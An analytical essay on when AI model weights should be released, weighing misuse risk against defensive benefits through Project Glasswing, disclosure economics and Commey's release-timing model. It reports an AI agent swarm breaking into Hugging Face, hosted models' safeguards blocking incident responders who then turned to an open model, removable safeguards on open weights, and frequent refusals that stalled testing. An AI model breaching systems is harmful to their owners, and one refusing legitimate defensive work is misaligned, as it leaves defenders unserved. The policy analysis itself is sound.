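A lag of a few months may still understate what an open model adds for an opportunistic misuser, because the best closed models often refuse to help him. A slightly weaker model that does the work is more useful to him than a stronger one that refuses. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

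GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. CAISI found that it rejected most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to develop exploits when the request didn't state a malicious purpose. But a misuser doesn't need the skill to remove the safeguards, because he can download a version that somebody else has altered. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term for such versions.

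Two factors reduce the difference in risk between open and closed models. First, finding software flaws is ordinary work for security staff, so the provider of a hosted model often can't tell whether a request is criminal and may help an attacker. Second, the largest open models need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore think the most capable open models add risk mainly through well-resourced actors, who are also the most likely to have substitutes.

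All of these are tests of ability, not records of crimes. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They knew of tools advertised on criminal markets, but not whether those tools used open models. In judging the risk to be low, they also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Because a model can sometimes break into a simulated company network unaided, there is good reason to recheck that assumption and how much defenders gain from the same models.

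### How small steps add up

Comparing a model with existing tools has a further weakness because every release adds to those tools. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on the simulated network. Kimi K3, launched a month later, reached step 17, so its developer could have argued that it got only six steps further than a model anyone could already download. The developer of the next model can then use step 17 as the baseline.

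Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 10 per cent to the expected harm from existing tools, and each new model adds 8 per cent. Every release passes, but after nine releases the expected harm has doubled, because 1.08^9 is about 2. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and decide whether to change the release threshold.

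The baseline can also mislead when nobody has released anything. Suppose two developers each have a model that would lead to $100 million of harm if published, and publishing both would do no more harm than publishing one, since criminals need only one. If each developer expects the other to publish, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no harm. Both then publish, and the public suffers $100 million of harm even though neither release added any at the margin. OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss was more reliable because it compared gpt-oss with models that were already out, not with predictions of what rivals would release.

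The comparison still holds for a single developer. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one deprives honest users and protects hardly anyone. A regulator setting a rule for all developers faces a different choice, because the rule affects which models will be available for the next comparison. She could measure each release against the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as January 2025, to show the cumulative increase in harm. But a fixed date becomes less informative with time, because it attributes to the newest model harm that earlier releases had already made possible. Unless she updates the other steps of the analysis, it also leaves out any defences people have built since.

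## How much does wide access help defenders?

Software companies and criminals can both use an AI model to look for flaws in a company's programs. If the company finds a flaw first and releases a fix, everyone who installs it is safer, including people who paid nothing for the search. This benefit to outsiders is a positive externality. It gives a planner a reason to widen access to the model, which she has to weigh against the harm from misuse.

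Suppose a volunteer maintains a small program that runs on a million computers. Searching it with a strong model would cost her 200 dollars and reveal a flaw that threatens her with 50 dollars of harm and everyone else with 10,000 dollars in total. The search would give society a net gain of 9,850 dollars, but she would lose 150 dollars if she paid for it herself. A high price or a long application form can therefore lead to too little defence, even if these obstacles look small compared with the total benefit.

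### Hidden trackers and careless neighbours

Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how much other car owners benefit from Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so those who fear the device have to be wary of every car in town. NBER's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, reports that car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston after Lojack arrived, by 35 per cent in Newark and by almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

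Lojack may not have caused all of those falls, but other crimes hardly changed, so a general drop in crime is an unlikely explanation. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the benefit to society of one more tracker in a high-crime area was as much as 15 times its cost. The owner who paid for it received less than a tenth of that benefit, so drivers bought too few trackers, and insurers' discounts were too small to make up the difference.

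A car tracker benefits other drivers only if it is hidden, because a sticker in the window would send the thief to the next car. Computer security includes both kinds of protection. A repair to a shared program helps everyone who installs it, but a bank that strengthens its own login page may push fraudsters towards a weaker bank.

Other people's neglect can also make protection less worthwhile. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, analysed this problem with airlines, where a carrier that checks its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb in luggage transferred from a careless one. In a simple version of their model, a firm would lose L in a break-in, faces a direct risk p that protection would remove, and has k unprotected partners, each with a chance q of passing on an intruder. Protection is then worth

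pL(1 − q)^k

to the firm, where the last factor is the chance that no partner lets an intruder in anyway. If L is 1 million dollars, p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, protection is worth 100,000 dollars when every partner is protected but only about 60,000 when ten are not. A firm that must pay 80,000 dollars for protection will buy it in the first case and not in the second. Identical firms can therefore settle into either of two stable patterns, in which all of them protect themselves or none do.

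Kunreuther and Heal (2002) concluded in a working paper that firms will then invest only with regulation, taxes or coordination through a body such as an industry association. Cheap access to a good model could also help. If such access cut the cost of protection below $60,000, the firm in the example would protect itself even with ten careless partners.

### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Security researchers have long argued about when to publish a software flaw. Publication tells attackers about the flaw, but it also warns users and pushes the vendor to fix it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A planner sets a protected period, after which the details become public, and the vendor decides when to release a patch to fix the flaw. Patching faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of its customers'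 losses, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner therefore shortens the protected period to speed up the vendor, but making it too short would expose users before a patch exists.

If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the planner can set an even earlier deadline, though this can leave the remaining users worse off. By convention, researchers now publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A deadline works by putting pressure on a vendor that could patch faster, so it does little to help a volunteer who already has more reports than she can read.

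AI models can produce thousands of reports of software flaws, for attackers as well as defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a model of software flaws in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker succeeds only if he finds one she missed. His chance of success is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10, which rises until p reaches 1/2 and then falls.

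| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better search tools make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. The calculation assumes that repairs are instant and that nobody adds new flaws, and both assumptions favor defenders.

Most software may still be near the top of the table. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 flaws while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The second search suggests that the first missed most of the flaws, though the two may have differed in effort.

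### Updates and vaccines

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying the norms of software disclosure to AI research. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It also depends on whether anyone has the resources to look for a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws often have a good fix that is easy to distribute, but someone who gets a scam call in a relative's cloned voice has no patch to install.

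Software patches are nonrival too, and millions of machines can download one the day it is released. But Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the serious flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) took two weeks on average to patch.

Biological weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws because they are in people's bodies, which nobody can update remotely. Scientists have to design a vaccine and test it on volunteers, factories have to make the doses, and health workers have to deliver them to people who may not want them. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Even with Operation Warp Speed, the American government's emergency vaccine programme, the first authorised doses came only in December, and most Americans waited until the following year. An AI model might shorten the design stage,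 but it would help much less with trials and manufacturing.

Some software is also hard to repair. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner for an update, and the maker of an old pump controller may have gone out of business.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders also need help after an attack has begun. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. CBS News reports that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which Hugging Face did not know when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to the disclosure, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, and the intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

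The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse them. It first tried leading hosted models, which according to CBS News included Claude Opus and Fable. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when such work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

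Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in this story, but it adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its staff needed a capable model that would do the work, and open weights are only one way to provide one. Diana Kelley, head of information security at Noma Security, makes a similar point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, blaming the lack of a verified way for incident responders to get past the safeguards. Anthropic had announced a verification programme for security professionals in May, but the uses it listed were searching for flaws and testing defences. A company in the middle of a break-in also has little time to apply.

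GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was several months behind the best closed models. This is stronger evidence for publishing somewhat older models, which attackers are more likely to have already, than for publishing the newest ones.

### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a narrower kind of access, called Project Glasswing. It kept its Mythos Preview model from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

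By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's update gives repair counts for individual cases, such as Mozilla's 271, but no total for all the partners.

The record is more detailed for Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the partners' work. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

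| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws, up from about 6 per cent in spring, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports.

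Some of the gap exists because many reports are recent and maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic also says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. VulnCheck counted 217 repairs, only 15 more than in September. Its figure is lower than Anthropic's because it covers only entries marked as fixed in a public ledger. VulnCheck also questions the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and still had nine to assess. The outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, though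 that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never bother to fix.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, so we can't tell from it whether the project prevented attacks.

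Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that in October Anthropic introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the findings themselves. It also reports the complaint that this shifts the checking onto the people with the least time. Wider access to the model would not by itself give maintainers more time.

The number of defenders who need the model depends on what they are defending. When a supplier repairs shared code, its customers benefit without having access to the model themselves. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so giving access to 200 well-chosen organisations can protect many others. But the customers still have to watch their own networks and respond to their own break-ins, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic expects that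 hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

One compromise is to share a model's findings without giving access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic began scanning customers' code this way in August, using Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. Subsidies are the standard remedy for a positive externality, but these credits will help most if maintainers can use them to check and fix reported flaws as well as to search for more.

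### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Google and OpenAI signed within days even though they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

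The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. It assumes that attackers already use advanced AI, and argues that defenders therefore need comparable models to detect attacks, rehearse them and respond. With open weights, many teams can search for flaws at once and outsiders can test the model itself. Closed models can also fail, and outsiders may not notice. If everyone depends on two or three providers, one stolen model or one outage affects them all. The attack on Hugging Face eight days earlier fits this argument well, since agents from a developer of closed models carried it out and an open model helped to investigate it.

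Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed a ban on them. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even if all went well. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

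Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories build, host or sell hardware for open models, and Anthropic sells closed ones. Their arguments also concern different dangers. The letter discusses attacks on computers and does not mention biology, so it gives no reason to expect defenders to win in biology. Amodei's example is little help in judging whether a hospital's security staff would be safer with an open model.

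The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Users can remove a flaw in open-source code from their own machines by installing the corrected version. Improved safeguards on an open model don't protect people in the same way, because a criminal can keep using the old copy.

### The time it takes to install a repair

For software, the claim that wide access protects people depends on whether defenders install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. Helping both sides find flaws faster can make this less likely, as we can show with invented but plausible numbers.

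| Days needed | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw | 60 | 2 |
| Defender writes a patch | 14 | 14 |
| Users install the patch | 30 | 30 |
| **Defender's total** | **104** | **46** |
| Attacker finds the flaw | 90 | 2 |
| Attacker builds a working attack | 20 | 3 |
| **Attacker's total** | **110** | **5** |

The model cuts defenders' total time by more than half, but they go from finishing six days before attackers to finishing 41 days after them. Defenders would finish first again if they had the model more than 41 days before attackers did, which is the idea behind a defender-first window such as Project Glasswing. Without that head start, they would have to speed up the later stages. Even if they wrote the patch in one day and users installed it in two, they would finish at the same time as attackers.

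Some organisations are getting faster at patching flaws. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through a new Anthropic product. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects mostly because they were fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a stranger's report.

Even then, a patch protects only the machines that install it, and its release can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find out what changed. Anthropic's figure of 629 counts the patches that maintainers released, whether or not users installed them. By August, four months after Glasswing began, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos at attacking individual flaws. In early November, more than 4,400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch that it knew of, though some may not be real.

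Defenders can also prepare for attacks they fail to prevent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the damage from a given spread of AI capabilities, and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy. To protect against a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving away a password, a company can make staff addresses harder to find (avoidance), train employees and limit what each account can reach (defence), and plan its response to a theft (remedy). It can also require a second proof of identity at login, which can stop an intruder with a stolen password whether or not anyone has patched a particular flaw.

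Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation alongside limits on the models. They expect those limits to become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Limits also block useful work, such as a student's questions about viruses. But adaptation takes time, and preparing for an engineered epidemic would mean having laboratories, vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment ready before the attack. Those preparations protect people who never paid for them, so private firms will provide too few unless governments pay for more.

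## When does release beat withholding?

When a developer withholds a model, criminals have to wait for a similar one, but so do most of the people defending against them. Giving 200 organisations early access doesn't help a volunteer defender who isn't included. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a 2026 preprint by Daniel Commey, compares release decisions by how long each group would have to wait. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in it, so it is more useful for showing what an argument for or against release depends on than for settling a particular case.

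### Four policies and three groups

Commey starts with a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. Under controlled access, people use the model on the provider's servers or through another restricted channel. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, or with hardly any. The table shows his illustrative starting values, in arbitrary units.

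| Policy | Benefits of access per year | Opportunistic misuse per year | One-time loss from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Defender-first window | 0.17 until publication, then 0.34 | 0.02 until publication, then 0.24 | 0.38, postponed |
| Open weights with safeguards | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The benefits include privacy, competition and local control. The one-time loss stands for the expected cost of being unable to recall the weights.

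If the developer withholds the model, both sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders, such as maintainers and small security teams, look for a substitute. Each group finds one at its own constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey starts with rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Opportunistic misusers do not search for a substitute, and the harm they do depends on how easy the developer makes access.

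The planner chooses the policy with the highest welfare,

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where b is the benefit of access, H is expected harm, I is the one-time loss and ρ is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. H includes opportunistic misuse and the harm from sophisticated adversaries. The latter depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and a wide gap does disproportionately more damage than a narrow one.

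### Who waits longer?

After t years of withholding, a group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt). At Commey's starting rates, that probability after one year is 39 per cent for adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. Publishing the weights would have given both groups the model. If the model is equally useful to both, publication raises defenders' expected capability at that date more than adversaries', because defenders are more likely to have lacked a substitute otherwise.

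The ordering is the same over the whole future. Under restriction, the discounted time that a group can expect to spend with the capability is

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

Under restriction, a group's discounted time with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Adversaries therefore get more time than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90.

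Publication may help defenders more if adversaries find substitutes faster, but that doesn't show that it does more good than harm. Opportunistic misusers are very slow to find substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full capability. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In an example from Commey, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, publication has still added more to adversaries' capabilities than to defenders' (0.68 against 0.61).

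Defenders can also be the faster group. If their rate is 1.5 and the adversaries' is 0.2, publication adds 3.7 times as much to what adversaries can do as to what defenders can do.

The model treats the two groups' searches as independent. This is hard to accept for AI, because when a rival publishes comparable weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, and any attacker could have downloaded it too. The difference in waiting times is likely to be smaller when a larger share of substitutes comes from public releases rather than theft, though a small team may still need longer to get a downloaded model working.

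### When does a threshold exist?

In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey shows when faster substitution is enough to make release the better choice. Let K be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. Under control they have to wait for a substitute, so they do only part of it, K × λ/(λ + ρ). Control prevents the rest. Let B be everything else that release changes, meaning the extra benefits and defence minus opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss. Release is better when

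B > K × ρ/(λ + ρ).

Suppose K is 100 million dollars and B is 30 million. With ρ at 0.35, the two sides are equal when λ is about 0.82, or an average wait of 15 months. If adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that, control prevents less than 30 million dollars of harm, so release is better. If they would take longer, control is better.

A threshold exists only if B lies between zero and K. If B is negative, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is severe, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. Release needs a positive B even when foreign intelligence services already have the capability, which people sometimes cite to defend a release. Their access only reduces the harm prevented by control to zero. If B is greater than K, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

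Better defence raises the threshold. If wide access led thousands of maintainers to repair their own code and raised B from 30 to 50 million dollars, release would beat withholding whenever adversaries needed less than about 34 months. So evidence that users repair their code matters as much as evidence about adversaries.

### Will the head start be long enough?

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender deploys protection, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years.

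The chance that the defender finishes in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the defender's chance of beating the adversaries if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one of them has finished by the time the window closes.

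| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 2 weeks | 9% |

The first row is Commey's example of a window that seems long but achieves little. Extending it would hardly help, because even an unlimited window would succeed only one time in nine. The second row uses his starting rates, which favour defenders. In the third row, the defenders are just as fast, but the public release comes too soon.

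*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back its weights until 28 August, having found that it was better at finding security flaws than planned. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The delay was meant for safety testing, so it is unfair to judge it only as a head start for defenders, but they did have flaws to fix. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 were public when the company announced the model. Maintainers may have quietly repaired some of the others, but they are unlikely to have repaired most of them in two weeks.

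Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows how uncertain μ can be. GLM-5.3 took about four months to nearly match it at attacking individual flaws, which suggests a λ of roughly 3. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw implies a μ of about 26 and a 90 per cent chance that patching finishes first. But maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of reported flaws by early November. If that took seven months, μ is about 0.23 and the chance falls to 7 per cent. The higher estimate omits flaws still waiting for a patch, while the lower one counts recent reports as failures. Neither includes the time users take to install a patch.

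*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also models release timing, as a contest in which the developer can release a model to everyone, give defenders a head start or withhold it from both sides. Defenders benefit from having better capabilities than the adversary, and much less from improvements that both sides share. A longer head start preserves their advantage for longer, but the losses from delay grow in proportion to its length. The adversary gains access only when the head start ends, so the analysis applies better when substitutes are scarce. Commey's formula also covers adversaries who find another model before then.

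### What the simulation found

At his starting values, Commey finds that the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Its welfare is −1.07, compared with −1.11 for open weights with safeguards, −1.46 for controlled access and −1.96 for minimally restricted weights. Only the differences between these figures matter, and the gap between the top two is small. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation because he allowed windows of at most two years.

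He then varied 13 inputs at once, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the cost of delay. He picked 2,048 combinations spread evenly over a reference range for each input, found the best policy for each combination, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best, reference ranges | Same, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
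| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of combinations and minimally restricted weights in 0.5 per cent. The share for controlled access more than quadruples with the wide ranges, although the only change is how far Commey let the inputs vary.

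These shares are not probabilities. The 43.6 per cent share for safeguarded release would be its chance of being best only if every combination in the reference ranges were equally likely and every combination outside them were impossible, and no evidence supports either assumption. Some wins were also nearly ties, with 118 of the window's 642 wins by less than 0.01.

The patterns within the simulation are more useful. Controlled access came out best in 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 per cent in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of wider access grew. Faster adversary substitution had a smaller effect, reducing controlled access's share from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. Someone who knew exactly how fast adversaries could find substitutes might therefore still choose the wrong policy.

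Commey's simulation does not reflect how doubtful some of its fixed assumptions are. He always ranks the benefits of access in the same order, with minimally restricted weights at the top and controlled access at the bottom, and varies only the size of the differences. He also keeps the discount rate at 0.35, so a loss ten years from now counts for 3 per cent of the same loss today. A lower rate would give more weight to permanent differences between policies, such as misuse that never stops, and less to a temporary delay.

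Safeguarded release does well partly because Commey assumes that removable safeguards still work on casual users. At his starting values, they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13 per cent. These figures seem plausible on the day of release, but Commey keeps the share deterred constant, and it probably falls as altered versions spread.

People also differ in how soon they can use published weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which rules out most volunteers and small hospitals. Commey extended the analysis to include delays between downloading a model and using it effectively. Immediate safeguarded release then beat the window only if defenders got the model working before sophisticated adversaries did.

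### Slow adoption and learning

Commey's planner chooses a policy once and learns nothing afterwards. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a planner who can spread a new technology gradually and watch for trouble. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming.

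In one model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In a numerical example, the initial chance that the technology will lead to a disaster is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to 3 per cent. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt first, and the most dangerous ones adopt last.

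A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to productivity, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. Faster growth therefore makes being locked in to the technology more harmful. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters comparatively little. Full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 per cent.

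The 60-year figure should not be taken as a forecast, because it uses a growth rate of 3.8 per cent, very close to the 4 per cent at which Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future. They prove that adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The result also depends on damage exceeding the technology's benefits once a disaster happens. Where damage is smaller, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

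### Does anyone learn without using it?

Mostly for simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same speed however many people use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that harms are discovered only through use. In his model, the more people adopt a technology in the first period, the more likely the planner is to discover any harm before the second.

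Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 36 per cent chance that it also causes damage of 3 in each. The second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Without learning, nobody should adopt the technology, because the expected gain per period is 1 − 0.36 × 3 = −0.08. The next table gives the expected gain over both periods when people learn only by using it.

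| Adoption in the first period | If the planner can withdraw it | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 44% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | −0.15 |

If the planner can withdraw the technology later, she should let everyone use it from the start. She expects to lose 0.08 in the first period, but she then learns whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 64 per cent chance that she can safely continue. If adoption is permanent, full use would reveal any harm too late to avoid it, so a limited trial is best, though it gains much less.

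If a laboratory could settle the question in the first period without public use, waiting would be worth 0.58 in both columns. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about where knowledge comes from. Both find that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious. Gans adds that a pessimistic planner may want some irreversible adoption because she would otherwise learn nothing.

For AI misuse, each assumption is partly right. Laboratory tests can measure how much a model improves a novice's chance of growing a virus, or how far it gets into a simulated company network, but not how many people will try to commit fraud once a model makes it easy. That depends on how people respond to access, and Gans expects laboratory tests to be least reliable where a technology interacts with human behaviour.

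Gans's case for speed fits hosted access well, because a provider can open a service to some users, watch what they do and close it again. Open weights fit the column for permanent adoption, but the most attractive row in that column, adoption at 44 per cent, is unavailable because a developer would learn nothing useful from publishing part of a model. It can publish a smaller model first, but that reveals less about the larger one. Publication also makes learning harder because the developer can't see what people do with their copies, whereas in Gans's model full adoption always reveals the harm.

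The case for a slow release is strongest for a model that is clearly ahead of every open one. Once equally capable weights are public, that capability can't be recalled, so waiting does little to preserve the choice to withhold it.

### Tiers and zones

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies left to themselves will usually adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. One remedy they propose is a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for damage adopt when they like while the others wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind improves on leaving firms alone. Such a rule requires much less information than calculating when each sector should adopt, although a regulator still has to know which sectors are dangerous.

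Two proposals for open-weight AI divide models in a similar way. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay freely downloadable. A model above a danger threshold that still had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank, a large medical database, shares its records. Other researchers could experiment in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release.

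Verified downloads, unlike hosted access, carry the risk that a recipient will leak the weights. If 500 approved researchers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. With 50 researchers, it is 5 per cent. Giving the weights to more defenders improves coverage but makes the window more likely to end early. Commey's model leaves out such leaks. A closed environment largely avoids the problem, but it won't suit a company that has to keep its data on its own machines.

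Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models in full, but should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. To choose the zone, reviewers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. They should judge what the model could do after an expert has altered it, because developers who release a model's weights can't rely on their safeguards surviving. The framework therefore classes an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

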